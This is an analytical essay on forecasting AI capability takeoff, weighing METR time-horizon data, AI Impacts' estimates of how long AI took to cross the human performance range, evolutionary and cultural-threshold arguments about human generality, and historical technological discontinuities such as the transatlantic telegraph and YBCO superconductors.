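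### Missing ingredient or growing reliability?

If failures on long tasks were random slips at a constant rate, the 50% horizon would be about 3.1 times the 80% horizon, whatever the repair rate. METR's original figures for GPT-5 give a ratio of 5.5, which would count against this simple reliability account if the figures were accurate. But METR (2026) suggests that correcting for errors in the human timings could lower recent 50% horizons by about 30% and perhaps raise 80% horizons by about 20%. Both corrections together would lower GPT-5's ratio to 3.2. METR is very unsure of these corrections and made them with newer models in mind, so the ratio doesn't settle whether that account is right.

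Repeated attempts at the same task are more informative. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance of success on each attempt, all six results would agree on only about 3% of tasks. Errors in these times are unlikely to explain the pattern alone, because many of the tasks GPT-5 always passed would really have to take people less than about 20 minutes, and many of those it always failed would have to take more than seven hours.

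GPT-5 therefore seems to have lacked abilities that some of these tasks required. It could have lacked fifty unrelated abilities rather than one general one. If developers added the fifty one at a time, the average horizon would rise smoothly.

If general agency depended on a single missing ingredient, the pattern would be more distinctive. After one change to the algorithm, failures that had persisted through several generations of models would disappear in unrelated fields at once, without new training in those fields. A large gain in one kind of task wouldn't be enough to show this. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) estimates that the model's 50% horizon, when it can't write out its reasoning, is probably 15 to 40 minutes. The same researchers had earlier expected such horizons to pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach 30 by the end of the decade. If the estimate holds,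 one release brought several years of expected progress. But the model scored close to the test's maximum, and a gain on short reasoning puzzles doesn't show that it can run a project.

A better test would give successive models jobs that their developers had not trained them for, and count how many attempts each model needed to learn them. The number should fall gradually and by different amounts in different fields if the reliability account is right, but steeply and in most fields together if Soares is right. To test Byrnes's account, researchers would also have to include small experimental systems that aren't LLMs, and repeat the test often, since he allows that a single training run could go from irrelevance to superintelligence.

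## Is human-level performance a special point on the curve?

Full automation of AI research and general agency would both arrive somewhere near human ability, so human level itself can seem like the critical value. This could mean that AI progress speeds up or slows down there. It could also mean that capability rises steadily through human level while its effects change abruptly, because employers can then replace people with AI.

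Both claims assume that human level is a single point, which is doubtful when abilities are uneven. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* discusses the habit of ranking minds on one line from low to high. A program that plays one game better than anyone still appears below people on that line, because people can do so much else. Suppose a job needs ten skills, and AI catches up with a typical worker in one more of them each year. After five years it is better than the worker at half the job and worse at the other half. By the time it matches the last skill, it has had nine years to improve beyond human level at the first. AI does not reach human level in any single year of that decade, although there is a definite year in which it could first replace the worker.

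### How wide is the human range?

People differ in ability, so "human level" covers a range even for a single skill. If that range is narrow, a steadily improving AI would quickly go from the bottom of it to the top, and the change would seem sudden.

In *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), Yudkowsky places a mouse, a chimpanzee, a "village idiot" and Einstein near the left end of a long scale of intelligence that continues far to the right. He puts the last two almost together because, he argues, their brains have the same parts, with at most a few "engine tweaks" between them. He also thinks that human ability reflects the accidents of evolution. Brains evolved for hunting and arguing over meat, not for physics, and people need their full concentration to multiply two three-digit numbers. On this view, the human level is not a natural stopping place, so there is no reason to expect AI progress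 to pause there.

AI Impacts, a research group that collects historical evidence on AI progress, disputes that the human range is narrow. Its *The range of human intelligence* cites a 1957 finding that the most productive researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. In one year of the Putnam, a mathematics competition for students, a third of the entrants scored zero and somebody scored 100. Similar anatomy doesn't imply similar performance either. The fastest people run a mile about four times as fast as mediocre runners, though their bodies have nearly identical designs.

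These comparisons are suggestive at best, since productivity also depends on training and motivation. AI Impacts adds that variation between people is weak evidence of how hard it is to build a better mind. Every generation brings new harmful mutations, so people would differ in ability however hard that is. A machine with a broken part can work far worse than an intact one, but that doesn't make the intact machine easy to improve.

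The two sides also use different scales. Scott Alexander's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (Slate Star Codex, 2017) illustrates the problem with a rough measure of brain size relative to body size, on which mice score 0.5, chimpanzees 2.5 and humans 7.5. The step from mouse to chimpanzee is larger than the step from chimpanzee to human as a ratio (a factor of five against three) but smaller as a difference (two units against five). Similarly, one can say that Einstein was slightly more intelligent than his colleagues and that slight differences matter enormously in physics, or that he was vastly more intelligent and that achievement in physics is proportional to intelligence. Both descriptions fit the same facts. For forecasting, the useful measure of the human range's width is how long AI takes to cross it.

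### How long AI took to cross it

AI Impacts has estimated this for several tasks.

| Task | Start of the crossing | End of the crossing | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draughts | Beginner, about 1956 | Best human, 1994 | About 38 years |
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Best human, 2006 | About 49 years |
| Go | Beginner, before 1987 | Best human, 2017 | Over 30 years |
| StarCraft (a real-time strategy game) | Beginner, 1998 | High professional, 2018 | About 21 years |
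| Detecting diabetic eye disease | Just below expert | Expert | About 10 years |
| Recognising images | Untrained person, 2012 | Trained person, 2015 | 3 years |

AI Impacts' dates for when programs entered the human range in chess, draughts and StarCraft are rough. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) takes its first rating, 800 points in 1957, from an unsourced diagram. *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* establishes only that programs reached beginner level before 1961. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020) notes that the game's built-in computer opponent had information that a human player would not.

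The human performance levels for the image test rest on even less data. For AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image* (2020), five people sorted pictures into categories, with five guesses per picture, and their median accuracy of 81% became the untrained level. The trained level came from one practised annotator, who got 5.1% of the pictures wrong. A highly talented person might have done better, in which case AI would have taken longer to cross the human range.

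Even so, most of these crossings took decades, which is hard to reconcile with a tiny gap between the village idiot and Einstein. Later crossings were quicker, but the table exaggerates that trend because it includes only completed crossings. If AI reached beginner level at some task in 2012 and will need 30 years to reach the top, the task can't appear in the table until 2042.

The games may also make the human range look wider than it is elsewhere. The first complete chess program already played like a beginner, so chess programs spent almost no time below the human range and 49 years inside it. For images, programs spent more than 14 years below the range and three inside it. Alexander suggests that the reason may be that bad chess players have powerful brains but can't apply most of that power to chess, whereas almost everybody sees well.

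If that is right, the range should be wide for skills that evolution never selected for and narrow for those it did. Alexander himself gives driving as a counterexample. It relies on vision and movement, yet in 2017 self-driving cars seemed to him stuck between the worst human drivers and the best. If the pattern holds anyway, the range should be wide for science, as it is for chess. Yudkowsky's remark that evolution did not adapt brains for research would then count against his own picture, because it would suggest that AI has a long way to go from poor scientist to great one. A commenter in the online discussion *How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum?* similarly observes that people seem to differ more in activities that only humans do, such as writing fiction, than in ones they share with animals, such as finding a way through a maze.

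AI can take a long time to cross the range of human ability and still finish abruptly. Go programs needed decades to reach the level of professionals, then passed them within months. As Alexander recalled, no program had beaten a professional in an even game by September 2015. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion, by four games to one. The speed of the crossing also depends on whether one measures research time or training time. AlphaZero went from random play to superhuman chess within hours of training, but researchers had needed decades to find a method that could do this. *How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum?* uses research time, but allows that training time may be a better guide to how fast a transformative AI would cross the range.

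### A steady rise that looks like a jump at human level

Since benchmark scores can't go above 100%, a curve will bend somewhere around the human baseline whenever people also score highly, simply because few questions remain. A chess rating has no fixed maximum and so avoids most of this problem. Under the Elo system, a player rated d points above an opponent should on average score

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

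per game, where a win counts one and a draw a half. A lead of 100 points is worth 64% whether the players are beginners or champions.

The Swedish Chess Computer Association rates programs by playing them against one another. Its list begins in 1984 with a best rating of 1631, according to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*. In 2006 the best program reached 2902 and passed Garry Kasparov, then the highest-rated human at 2851, and by July 2020 the record was 3558. The best rating rose about 58 points a year before the crossing and 47 a year in the 14 years after it, so the trend hardly changed at human level. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* treats the rise from 1984 to 2018 as a straight line, with one notable jump in 2008 worth about four years of progress, which came partly from faster hardware in the tests.

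The same ratings look very different when the formula turns them into results against a player of Kasparov's strength.

| Year | Best program's rating | Expected score against a player rated 2851 |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 1631 | 0.1% |
| 2006 | 2902 | 57% |
| 2020 | 3558 | 98% |

The comparison is approximate, because programs and people earned their ratings mostly against different opponents. Somebody who followed only the right-hand column would have seen years of scores near zero, a fairly quick rise and then a plateau. The rise would have been steepest when human and machine were equal. At 50 rating points a year, the expected score goes from 10% to 90% in about 15 years, less than a third of the time programs took to get there from beginner level. The programs did not start improving faster when they reached human level. The rise is steepest there because the score measures them against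 a human.

Progress in computer chess did eventually slow. Adrien (2024), writing for the website Techno-Science, gives a top rating of 3586 in November 2024, only 28 points higher than in 2020. By then the programs were about 700 points above the best human, so reaching human level is a poor explanation for the slowdown. Even ratings may have a practical limit, because programs that hardly ever lose will mostly draw with each other, and further improvements then barely affect their ratings.

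Percentages can also be converted into a less misleading measure, such as the time it takes to halve the error rate. *Performance Trends in AI* (2017) first described progress on ImageNet, the image test in the table, as slowing down. It then corrected this, because on a logarithmic scale of errors the improvement from 2010 to 2016 was roughly a straight line with one jump in 2012. A program also first beat AI Impacts' untrained volunteers that year, but the jump came from the arrival of deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, and would have been the same if the volunteers had scored 60% or 95%.

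### Recent crossings

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples and applies it to a new grid. Human test-takers averaged 60%. The best AI score rose from 3% in May 2025 to 84.6% in February 2026, so models went from almost complete failure to well above the average test-taker in nine months. OpenAI's own table lists a score of 95% for September 2026.

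Whether progress then slowed depends on the scale:

| Measure of progress | May 2025 to February 2026 | February to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points gained per month | 9.1 | 1.5 |
| Time to halve the error rate | 3.4 months | 4.3 months |
| Gain in log-odds per month | 0.58 | 0.18 |

Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, and they stretch the scale near 0% and 100%. Progress slowed sixfold when measured in percentage points, but by about a fifth when measured in halvings of the error rate. None of the three measures shows whether the slope changed at the 60% baseline, because the models passed it during the first period. Finding out would require several results just below the baseline and several just above it, all from the same testers.

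The human baseline can also move. ConceptARC is an easier set of puzzles of the same kind. According to *Progress in artificial intelligence*, a Wikipedia article, people scored 91% on it in research from 2023, well ahead of GPT-4. In research from 2025, people's answer grids were right only 73% of the time, and the best models scored above 77%. Those models were still 14 points below the 2023 human score. The claim that AI has passed human level on ConceptARC depends more on the 18-point drop in the human score than on the models' lead.

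Comparing many tasks is a better way to look for a special point than studying one curve. If reaching human level changes the pace of progress, then tasks on which AI reached it in 1994, 2006, 2015 and 2025 should each show a bend at that time, on a scale that doesn't itself create one. If new methods change the pace, many tasks should bend at the same date, whether AI was far below human level or far above it. Chess shows no clear bend at human level, and the jump on ImageNet coincided with a new method. These are only two cases, but they favour the second explanation.

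### Why human level might still matter

Language models get much of their ability by imitating human writing. The internet contains plenty of ordinary reasoning but very little by people like Einstein, so models could reach an ordinary person's level quickly and improve more slowly once good examples run short. Yudkowsky has since said he was wrong about how long AI would take to get from apparent village idiot to apparent Einstein, though he pointed out that the time so far was less than 7% of AI's 75-year history. Imitation could explain that slow progress even if human minds are close together in intelligence.

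A slowdown of this kind should appear only where models depend on human examples. Go programs did not slow down this way. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) reports that the version of AlphaGo DeepMind revealed in October 2017 had learned entirely from games against itself. It won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten the world's top-ranked player that May. That win rate implies an Elo lead of about 360 points, gained in five months just above human level.

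The rules of Go determine who has won, but in many other fields people have to judge the answers, so a test can hide progress beyond the judges' own level. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, studies of this eye disease usually treat the pooled opinion of several experts as the correct diagnosis. A program can outscore any one of those experts on such a test. But if it spots something that the whole panel missed, it loses marks, so its score will level off near human level however good it becomes.

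The economic argument concerns AI's effects rather than its capability. A firm that wants to double its output still has to find more workers if AI only assists them, but it can buy more computing power instead if AI can replace them. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* describes this argument as weak, because people vary in skill and a machine's advantage over them varies from task to task, so there would be many small replacements at different times.

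AI Impacts also doubts that crossing a valuable threshold produces a sudden gain. If guns became a hundred times as useful once their bullets flew faster than 500 metres a second, manufacturers would spend up to a hundred times as much to reach that speed. The first such gun would then be far better than its predecessors but also far more expensive. By the same reasoning, the first AI that could replace a lawyer might cost nearly as much as the lawyer. This is less reassuring for software than for guns, because running costs can fall quickly after the first success, but it makes an overnight change less likely.

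Uneven abilities could still make one date important. By the time self-driving cars are safe enough for every road, they may be far better than people at noticing bicycles, so cycling could suddenly become safer when the cars become common. AI Impacts replies that people can often borrow a machine's strengths earlier, as drivers already do with satellite navigation. BCG's *AGI timeline what CEOs need to know* describes a similar division of labour in offices, where people oversee AI at what it does well and spend most of their time on what it does badly. But people can't borrow some strengths, such as a computer's fast reactions, which don't help a driver who is steering.

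Human-level performance matters most in AI research, because AI systems that reach it could improve AI itself. AI Impacts notes that this feedback might begin once AI matches people at AI development, well before it reaches human level in general. The important threshold would then be the level of ability that AI research requires, although bottleneck tasks could delay the effect.

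## What does human evolution show about a threshold of generality?

Yudkowsky and Soares give the gap in power between humans and chimpanzees as their main evidence for thresholds. That gap opened in the roughly seven million years since the two lineages separated. If a modest change in biology made humans so much more powerful, a modest change in an AI's design might do the same for AI. There is no second case of general intelligence to compare with this one, so the argument depends heavily on what exactly changed.

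### The argument from apes to humans

Yudkowsky gave the argument its fullest form in 2013, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He argues that most of the difference between humans and their ape-like ancestors lies in how the brain works, rather than in its fourfold difference in size. Selection can change the size of an organ quickly, so humans would have evolved much sooner if the brain had only needed to grow. The fourfold figure does rule out the pessimistic idea that better thinking always needs exponentially more hardware.

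Yudkowsky learns more from the fact that brains grew at all. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same thinking on 19%. If extra thinking were worth little, selection would favour a smaller brain, and the body would use the saved energy elsewhere. The brains of human ancestors got bigger instead, so he infers that better algorithms must have made additional brain tissue more valuable. He also sees no sign that each improvement took ten times as long as the last, though he admits that this is hard to quantify.

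He reads these facts as evidence that each additional unit of selection pressure produced the same gain in intelligence, or a slightly larger one. The abrupt change in his 2013 scenario comes mainly from feedback, because a mind that improves itself does so faster as it gets smarter. He later came to attribute the abruptness mostly to a jump in the returns themselves.

Even steady returns are hard to establish from fossils. Yudkowsky thinks selection for intelligence probably intensified over time. If the pressure doubled while brains improved at a constant pace, each unit of pressure was achieving half as much. Brain growth also depended on both how much extra brain tissue improved thinking and how much better thinking increased the number of surviving children. Yudkowsky illustrates that better thinking need not lead to more children with the mathematician John von Neumann, who had only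 one.

### Christiano's reply and Yudkowsky's answer

Christiano accepts that human abilities grew abruptly, but argues that selection did not favour science or technology in chimpanzees, whereas AI developers want useful systems throughout development. He gives two reasons why selection could leave a valuable ability undeveloped and then improve it quickly. First, culture mainly benefits groups, while selection acts mostly on individuals, who gain little by passing on their knowledge. Second, the traits that selection favours can change quickly when a species or its environment changes.

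Scott Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, compares this to a company that designs excellent products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. Once it sets one up, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight. Such a jump can happen only if the chief executive has ignored profit for years.

In the 2021 debate between Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky answered that chimpanzees are nearly useless because they aren't general. Building a nuclear plant takes chemistry, metallurgy and much else, and evolution never selected any animal for skill in all of these. Human brains evolved for chipping handaxes and outwitting other people, but they can do these things anyway. He argued that since selection had added only a limited number of genes, some small change in design must make brains capable in many fields at once. He granted that the curve of progress should look at least somewhat different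 when developers aim for generality, but he accused Christiano of assuming smooth progress by default once the evolutionary case was set aside.

If the new abilities came from changes in the brain, Yudkowsky is right that such a change exists, but that doesn't show how abrupt progress would be for someone who is looking for it. Christiano's reply depends on partial generality being useful enough that developers acquire it piece by piece. Events since 2021 favour him on that point, because companies pay for language models that can write code and draft documents but can't run a project alone. Yudkowsky had already described the generality of such models as weirdly shallow, and he could say that the deeper kind is still to come.

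Developers might also miss a simple change, as natural selection did. Richard Ngo, in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, notes that AI researchers dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a critical book about them. He doubts that anyone studying chimpanzees would have predicted the huge benefits of cultural learning without having seen an example. He estimates only a 30% chance that humans will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AIs.

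Ngo adds that people set a neural network's training goal and an automatic procedure adjusts its parameters, so people don't design its inner workings. If developers can't specify the ability they want, they may train on whatever is easy to measure and hope that the rest follows. In that case, wanting a useful system doesn't ensure smooth progress. He also suspects that new ideas now matter more when there is more compute to use them with, so an idea that comes late would cause a bigger jump than it would have earlier.

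### A threshold in copying

The cultural explanation instead puts the threshold at the point where people started to pass on knowledge reliably enough for it to build up over generations beyond what any individual could invent. Researchers call this cumulative culture, and on this account it made people powerful. A person alone on an island, for example, would not invent metallurgy. Young children and chimpanzees do about equally well on tests of how physical objects behave, but children are far better at learning by imitation.

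A simple model shows why reliability might matter so much. Suppose a group knows K skills, and each generation passes on a share f of them. It also discovers i skills from scratch and derives g new skills from each one it already has. The next generation then knows

(f + g)K + i

skills. If f + g is below one, losses eventually catch up with gains and knowledge settles at i/(1 − f − g). If f + g is above one, gains exceed losses and knowledge keeps growing. The table starts from no skills at all, with i = 1 and g = 0.02.

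| Share of skills passed on (f) | Skills after 70 generations | Skills after 700 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 95% | 29 | 33 |
| 97% | 51 | 100 |
| 98% | 70 | 700 |
| 99% | 101 | about 106,000 |

The threshold is at 98%. After 70 generations, or about 1,750 years, the group just above it knows only twice as much as the group just below it. After 17,500 years, it knows about a thousand times as much. Nothing in this model jumps, and the threshold only determines whether growth continues. (The model has no limit on how much a group can remember, so the last figure is only an illustration.)

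Ngo makes a similar calculation, drawing on work by Lewis and Laland. Raising the chance of copying a skill correctly from 90% to 95% doubles the expected length of the chain of people who pass it on. Better memory or social skills could therefore have made culture useful rather abruptly. Ngo considers three kinds of explanation for why other animals lack advanced culture, and gives this kind a 40% chance of being the most important. He gives 45% to weak selection for cultural skills, as Christiano's reply requires, and 15% to those skills being too complex to evolve without more general intelligence. These are rough personal estimates. He also notes a difficulty for the weak-selection view, which is that chimpanzees show altruism even though it faces similar obstacles. Early forms of culture might have been able to spread through families in the same way.

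Yudkowsky had anticipated the cultural explanation, which implies that if humans gained most of their power by crossing a single threshold in communication, AI can't gain as much by crossing it again. He replied that humans may be only slightly past the threshold, because speech and writing transfer skills poorly, whereas AIs could copy theirs whole. He acknowledged that going from no accumulation to 1% may be worth far more than going from 1% to 99%, but he pointed to the large gains that followed the printing press as evidence against this. He concluded that a supposed one-time gain is hard to confirm or refute from growth records alone.

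### Henrich's model and its critics

In *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich applied this kind of reasoning to Tasmania. People reached it on foot about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut it off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tools, while Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more.

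Excavations suggest that Tasmanians lost some of their technology. At Rocky Cape, there were three stone tools for every bone tool 7,000 years ago and 15 for every one 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappeared from the record about 3,500 years ago. Fish bones disappeared about 3,800 years ago, although one archaeologist argues that they came from the stomachs of seals and that Tasmanians may never have fished. Henrich's argument doesn't depend on the fishing. If he is right about the other losses, the technology of a people with fully modern brains can decline for thousands of years.

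Henrich's explanation builds on earlier work by Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson. In his account, everyone tries to copy the most skilful person. Most do worse, but a few do better by luck or experiment, and the next generation copies the best of them. A larger group of learners is more likely to include someone who does exceptionally well.

*Chapter 13 Demography*, from an online textbook, simulates the process. The most common result falls short of the best person's skill by α, and σ measures how widely results vary around it. They follow a Gumbel distribution, which has a long tail of unusually good results. With N learners, the average skill changes in each round by about

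σ(ln N + 0.577) − α

so a group keeps a skill only if N is at least e^(α/σ − 0.577). For a simple skill with α/σ = 7, the formula gives a critical population of 616, and for a complex one with α/σ = 9 it gives 4,550. The textbook's simulations give 639 and 4,806.

Skill declines in groups below the critical size and grows in groups above it, but the rate changes gradually with group size. If σ = 1, a group of 500 loses 0.21 units of the simple skill per round and a group of 700 gains 0.13. Better teaching could lower α, which would allow a smaller group to maintain the same skill.

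*Greater than the sum of its parts?* presents a later model in which innovation also affects population size. Some new combinations of skills let the land support more people, and a larger population can sustain more skills. As a result, small changes in population have disproportionate effects on how much a group knows.

According to *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, Bentley and O'Brien suspect that Henrich's result depends on his assumptions of a long-tailed distribution and of everyone copying the most skilled. Under Henrich's assumptions, each tenfold increase in learners raises the expected best result by about 1.8 standard deviations. But with a normal distribution, the gain is only 0.73 standard deviations from 100 to 1,000 learners, and 0.61 from 1,000 to 10,000.

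Baldini (2013), in *Revisiting the effect of population size on cumulative cultural evolution*, objects that Henrich's model lets every learner observe the whole population. When people learn from realistically small networks, network size and the rate of copying errors usually matter more than population size.

The field evidence is mixed. Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013), in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, compared 40 farming and herding groups and found that larger ones had more varied and more complex toolkits. Other tests had given conflicting results. *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* cites anthropological evidence that some small populations maintain very complex technology. *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016) makes the broadest case against Henrich's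 model and a later one based on it.

These criticisms weaken the claim that population size was the critical quantity, but it is still true that knowledge can't build up if a group loses it faster than it gains it. Copying accuracy, the size of learning networks, population size and the rate of invention could all push a group past this threshold, and researchers are trying, long after the event, to work out which did.

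### What an observer would have seen

Yudkowsky describes a fourfold increase in brain size over about five million years. At 25 years per generation, brains grew by an average of 0.0007% per generation, too little for anyone alive at the time to notice.

Even a complete set of skulls would have done little to help an observer predict the rise of humans. Alexander recounts Yudkowsky's point that the number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and again from chimpanzees to humans. Someone who had seen how little the first increase changed would have had no reason to expect much from the second. Neanderthals may even have had larger brains than modern humans, so a ranking by brain size could have put the wrong species first.

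The effects of human evolution appeared long after the biological changes. Our species is roughly 300,000 years old, but farming began only about 10,000 years ago. Toolmaking had become sophisticated well before then. Henrich mentions barbed bone points from Africa that archaeologists have dated to 89,000 years ago. Fogarty (2017) describes a heated debate about which features of modern human behaviour allowed so much culture to accumulate. Without an answer, nobody can say when humans crossed the threshold, or whether there was only one.

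How sudden the change looks also depends on the timescale. Alexander scales the 500 million years since the Cambrian period to the history of AI since 1955, which turns the seven million years since the split from chimpanzees into about one year. He calls the comparison very forced, and we can see why, because on the same scale everything from the first farms to the present would take about 12 hours. Evolution and AI research have no common unit of time, so we can't use human evolution to predict whether a takeoff would last years or days.

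The human record therefore shows that a widely watched measure could have given no warning of an enormous change, or even levelled off before the effects arrived. It does not support the idea that a new kind of mind must have immediate effects. The delay could be much shorter for an AI because it would start with human libraries, laboratories and factories, but the fossils provide no evidence for this.

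### Does the comparison apply to AI?

Some versions of the sharp left turn compare AI training to evolution. Evolution slowly produced brains, which then learned far faster than genes could change. Training might likewise produce a system whose own learning suddenly outpaces the training process. Quintin Pope rejects this comparison in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). An animal's genes don't record what it learns, so most of that learning dies with it. Once humans could pass on a lifetime's learning through culture, they began to use an enormous amount of knowledge that would previously have been lost.

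AI developers already use the same resource. Language models learn from the written record of human culture from the start of their training, and developers can copy the trained model exactly. In the simple model above, f is already close to one for anything stored in a language model's parameters. Pope concludes that the human case gives no reason to expect a similar jump in AI.

One possible reply is that having access to culture isn't the same as being able to use it. A chimpanzee can't learn from the books in a library, and a model could likewise gain the ability to combine what it has read quite suddenly. Language models have so far improved fairly steadily at using what they read, which is evidence against this reply but doesn't refute it.

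A stronger objection starts from Byrnes's point that people invented farming and science themselves. An AI's ability to learn from human texts doesn't show that it could make such inventions. That depends on g, the amount of new knowledge a system produces from what it already has, and perfect copying doesn't show how large g is.

Exact copying might also create a new threshold. Developers can duplicate a model, but what one copy works out during a job doesn't automatically enter the other copies' parameters. Human written culture reaches every copy, but the copies' own discoveries mostly reach later models only if someone records them and trains on them. If AIs began to share these discoveries reliably, f would rise for knowledge they had produced themselves. This would fit Yudkowsky's suggestion that humans have used only a small part of what communication can offer.

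Pope's argument still removes the most direct lesson from human evolution, because AI has no equivalent of the untapped learning that culture released. A laboratory could look for a new cultural threshold among AIs by recording what share of its systems' discoveries later systems retain and how many new discoveries they build on each one. It would need to measure those rates directly, because the total number of discoveries could look much the same on either side of the threshold for dozens of generations.

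## Were past technological jumps preceded by visible smooth trends?

Unlike early humans, shipowners, armies and physicists left plenty of measurements to extrapolate from, at least for the last two centuries. We can therefore check whether there was any warning before an abrupt change in technology.

AI Impacts searched these records for discontinuities between 2015 and 2020. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) covers 38 trends, from the size of ships to deaths from syphilis. Ten events each brought more than a century of past progress at once on some metric and clearly broke with the earlier trend. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes the ten events and what may have caused them. (She gives the number of trends as 37 at the start and 38 at the end.)

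### Turning a jump into years

The researchers first work out how fast a metric was improving before the jump. They then calculate how long the new gain would have taken at that rate, and subtract the time that actually passed:

size of jump in years = (new value − last value) / past rate − years since last value

One example is superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance, but only below a certain temperature. Physicists have long looked for ones that work at higher temperatures. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature*, the record rose from about 4 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero) in 1911 to 35 in 1986, an average of 0.41 kelvin a year. In 1987, a ceramic known as YBCO reached 93 kelvin. That gain of 58 kelvin took one year, but would have taken 141 at the earlier rate.

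| Year | Event | Metric | Years of past progress at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | Height of the tallest structure | About 8,500 |
| 1858 | SS *Great Eastern* | Size of the largest ship | About 400 |
| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| 1866 | Second transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
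| 1918 | Paris Gun, a German long-range gun | Altitude reached by an object | 227 |
| 1919 | First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of travel across the Atlantic | 351 |
| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | Longest bridge span | 132 |
| 1945 | Nuclear weapons | Explosive power per kilogram | About 7,000 |
| 1957 | Intercontinental ballistic missile | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
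| 1987 | YBCO | Warmest superconductor | 140 |

These numbers are less exact than they look because they depend on the shape the researchers assumed for the earlier trend. They treated the superconductor record as a straight line. If they had assumed constant percentage growth, about 2.9% a year, the same jump would equal only 33 years of progress on the earlier trend, and YBCO would no longer be on the list. For nuclear weapons they did assume constant percentage growth, and a straight line would make that jump equal to 3.8 million years of progress.

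The investigation also can't establish how often technology jumps, because it favored metrics that seemed likely to contain a jump. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains that the researchers collected about ninety suggestions, partly by offering a bounty and by searching the web for pictures of abrupt graphs. Twelve of the 38 trends had a large, clear jump, and AI Impacts treats such figures as a loose upper bound for similar technologies. The cases also aren't independent, since four of the ten events come from measures of speed across the same ocean.

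The choice of metric matters as much as the choice of technology. Grace separates features of products, such as a ship's size or a gun's rate of fire, from other metrics, such as overall performance and value for money. The 16 product features averaged 4.6 jumps of at least ten years, compared with 0.7 for the other 22 metrics. This fits Christiano's view that progress is smoother on metrics people are trying hard to improve, since few people care about a ship's size for its own sake. The support is weak because only three of the trends measured value for money, and these were so hard to measure that the researchers could easily have missed a jump.

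Sharp changes in growth rate often coincided with jumps. This happened at least once in 14 of the 15 trends whose growth rates changed sharply, though Grace made this count quickly and thinks somebody should check it. After YBCO, for instance, the superconductor temperature record rose by 5.7 kelvin a year instead of 0.41. A jump can also be followed by a long period without progress. The Egyptians raised the height record from 62.5 metres to 146.5 in about a century, then nobody built anything taller for nearly 4,000 years.

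### Cables, planes, ceramics and bombs

Until 1858, a message crossed the Atlantic by ship, which took at least nine days. Ships had been getting gradually faster, and their crossing times gave no sign of an abrupt change. Telegraphs already worked on land, but they couldn't cross an ocean, so the record of transatlantic message speeds left them out. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* notes that a measure this narrow is more likely to jump. The attempts to lay a cable were public, and the first had failed in 1857. Any newspaper reader could have worked out that a successful cable would cut the time for a short message from days to hours.

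An observer could not have predicted when a lasting transatlantic telegraph cable would arrive. The 1858 cable failed within weeks. Its promoter, Cyrus Field, did not raise the money for another attempt until 1864, and the new cable snapped in 1865 after more than a thousand miles had been laid. A lasting cable was completed in 1866. The 1858 cable had already shown that a transatlantic telegraph was possible, but the 1866 cable still advanced message speed by the equivalent of 1,335 years of progress at the earlier rate.

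On other measures there was hardly any jump. The first cable took more than 16 hours to carry 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for a message longer than about 1,400 words. A broader measure, the amount of information a link can carry multiplied by the distance it covers, rose smoothly from 1840 to 2015.

The speed record for crossing the Atlantic jumped in 1919 because aircraft range, which the record didn't show but anyone could have looked up, had passed a threshold. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liner in 1909. Planes then improved much faster than ships, but they couldn't compete for the Atlantic record until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. When John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the crossing in a modified bomber, they flew at four times the speed of the record-holding liner,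 so sixteen years of steady gains in aircraft speed appeared in the record all at once. People had expected the crossing. The *Daily Mail* had offered a large prize for it, and several teams were competing.

The same thing happened with missiles, and here physics fixed the minimum size of the jump. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, like a thrown stone, so it can only go far if it goes fast. If we ignore air resistance and the curve of the Earth, a missile launched at 45 degrees that lands a distance R away has an average speed over the ground of

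√(gR/2)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For the shortest Atlantic crossing, about 2,600 kilometres, this comes to roughly 7,000 knots. The fastest plane in AI Impacts' data before 1957 crossed at 288. Unless planes caught up first, the first missile with enough range had to break the speed record by a factor of about 24. Grace therefore thinks that someone who tracked the speed of rockets could have forecast the jump, although in the 1950s the best figures were military secrets.

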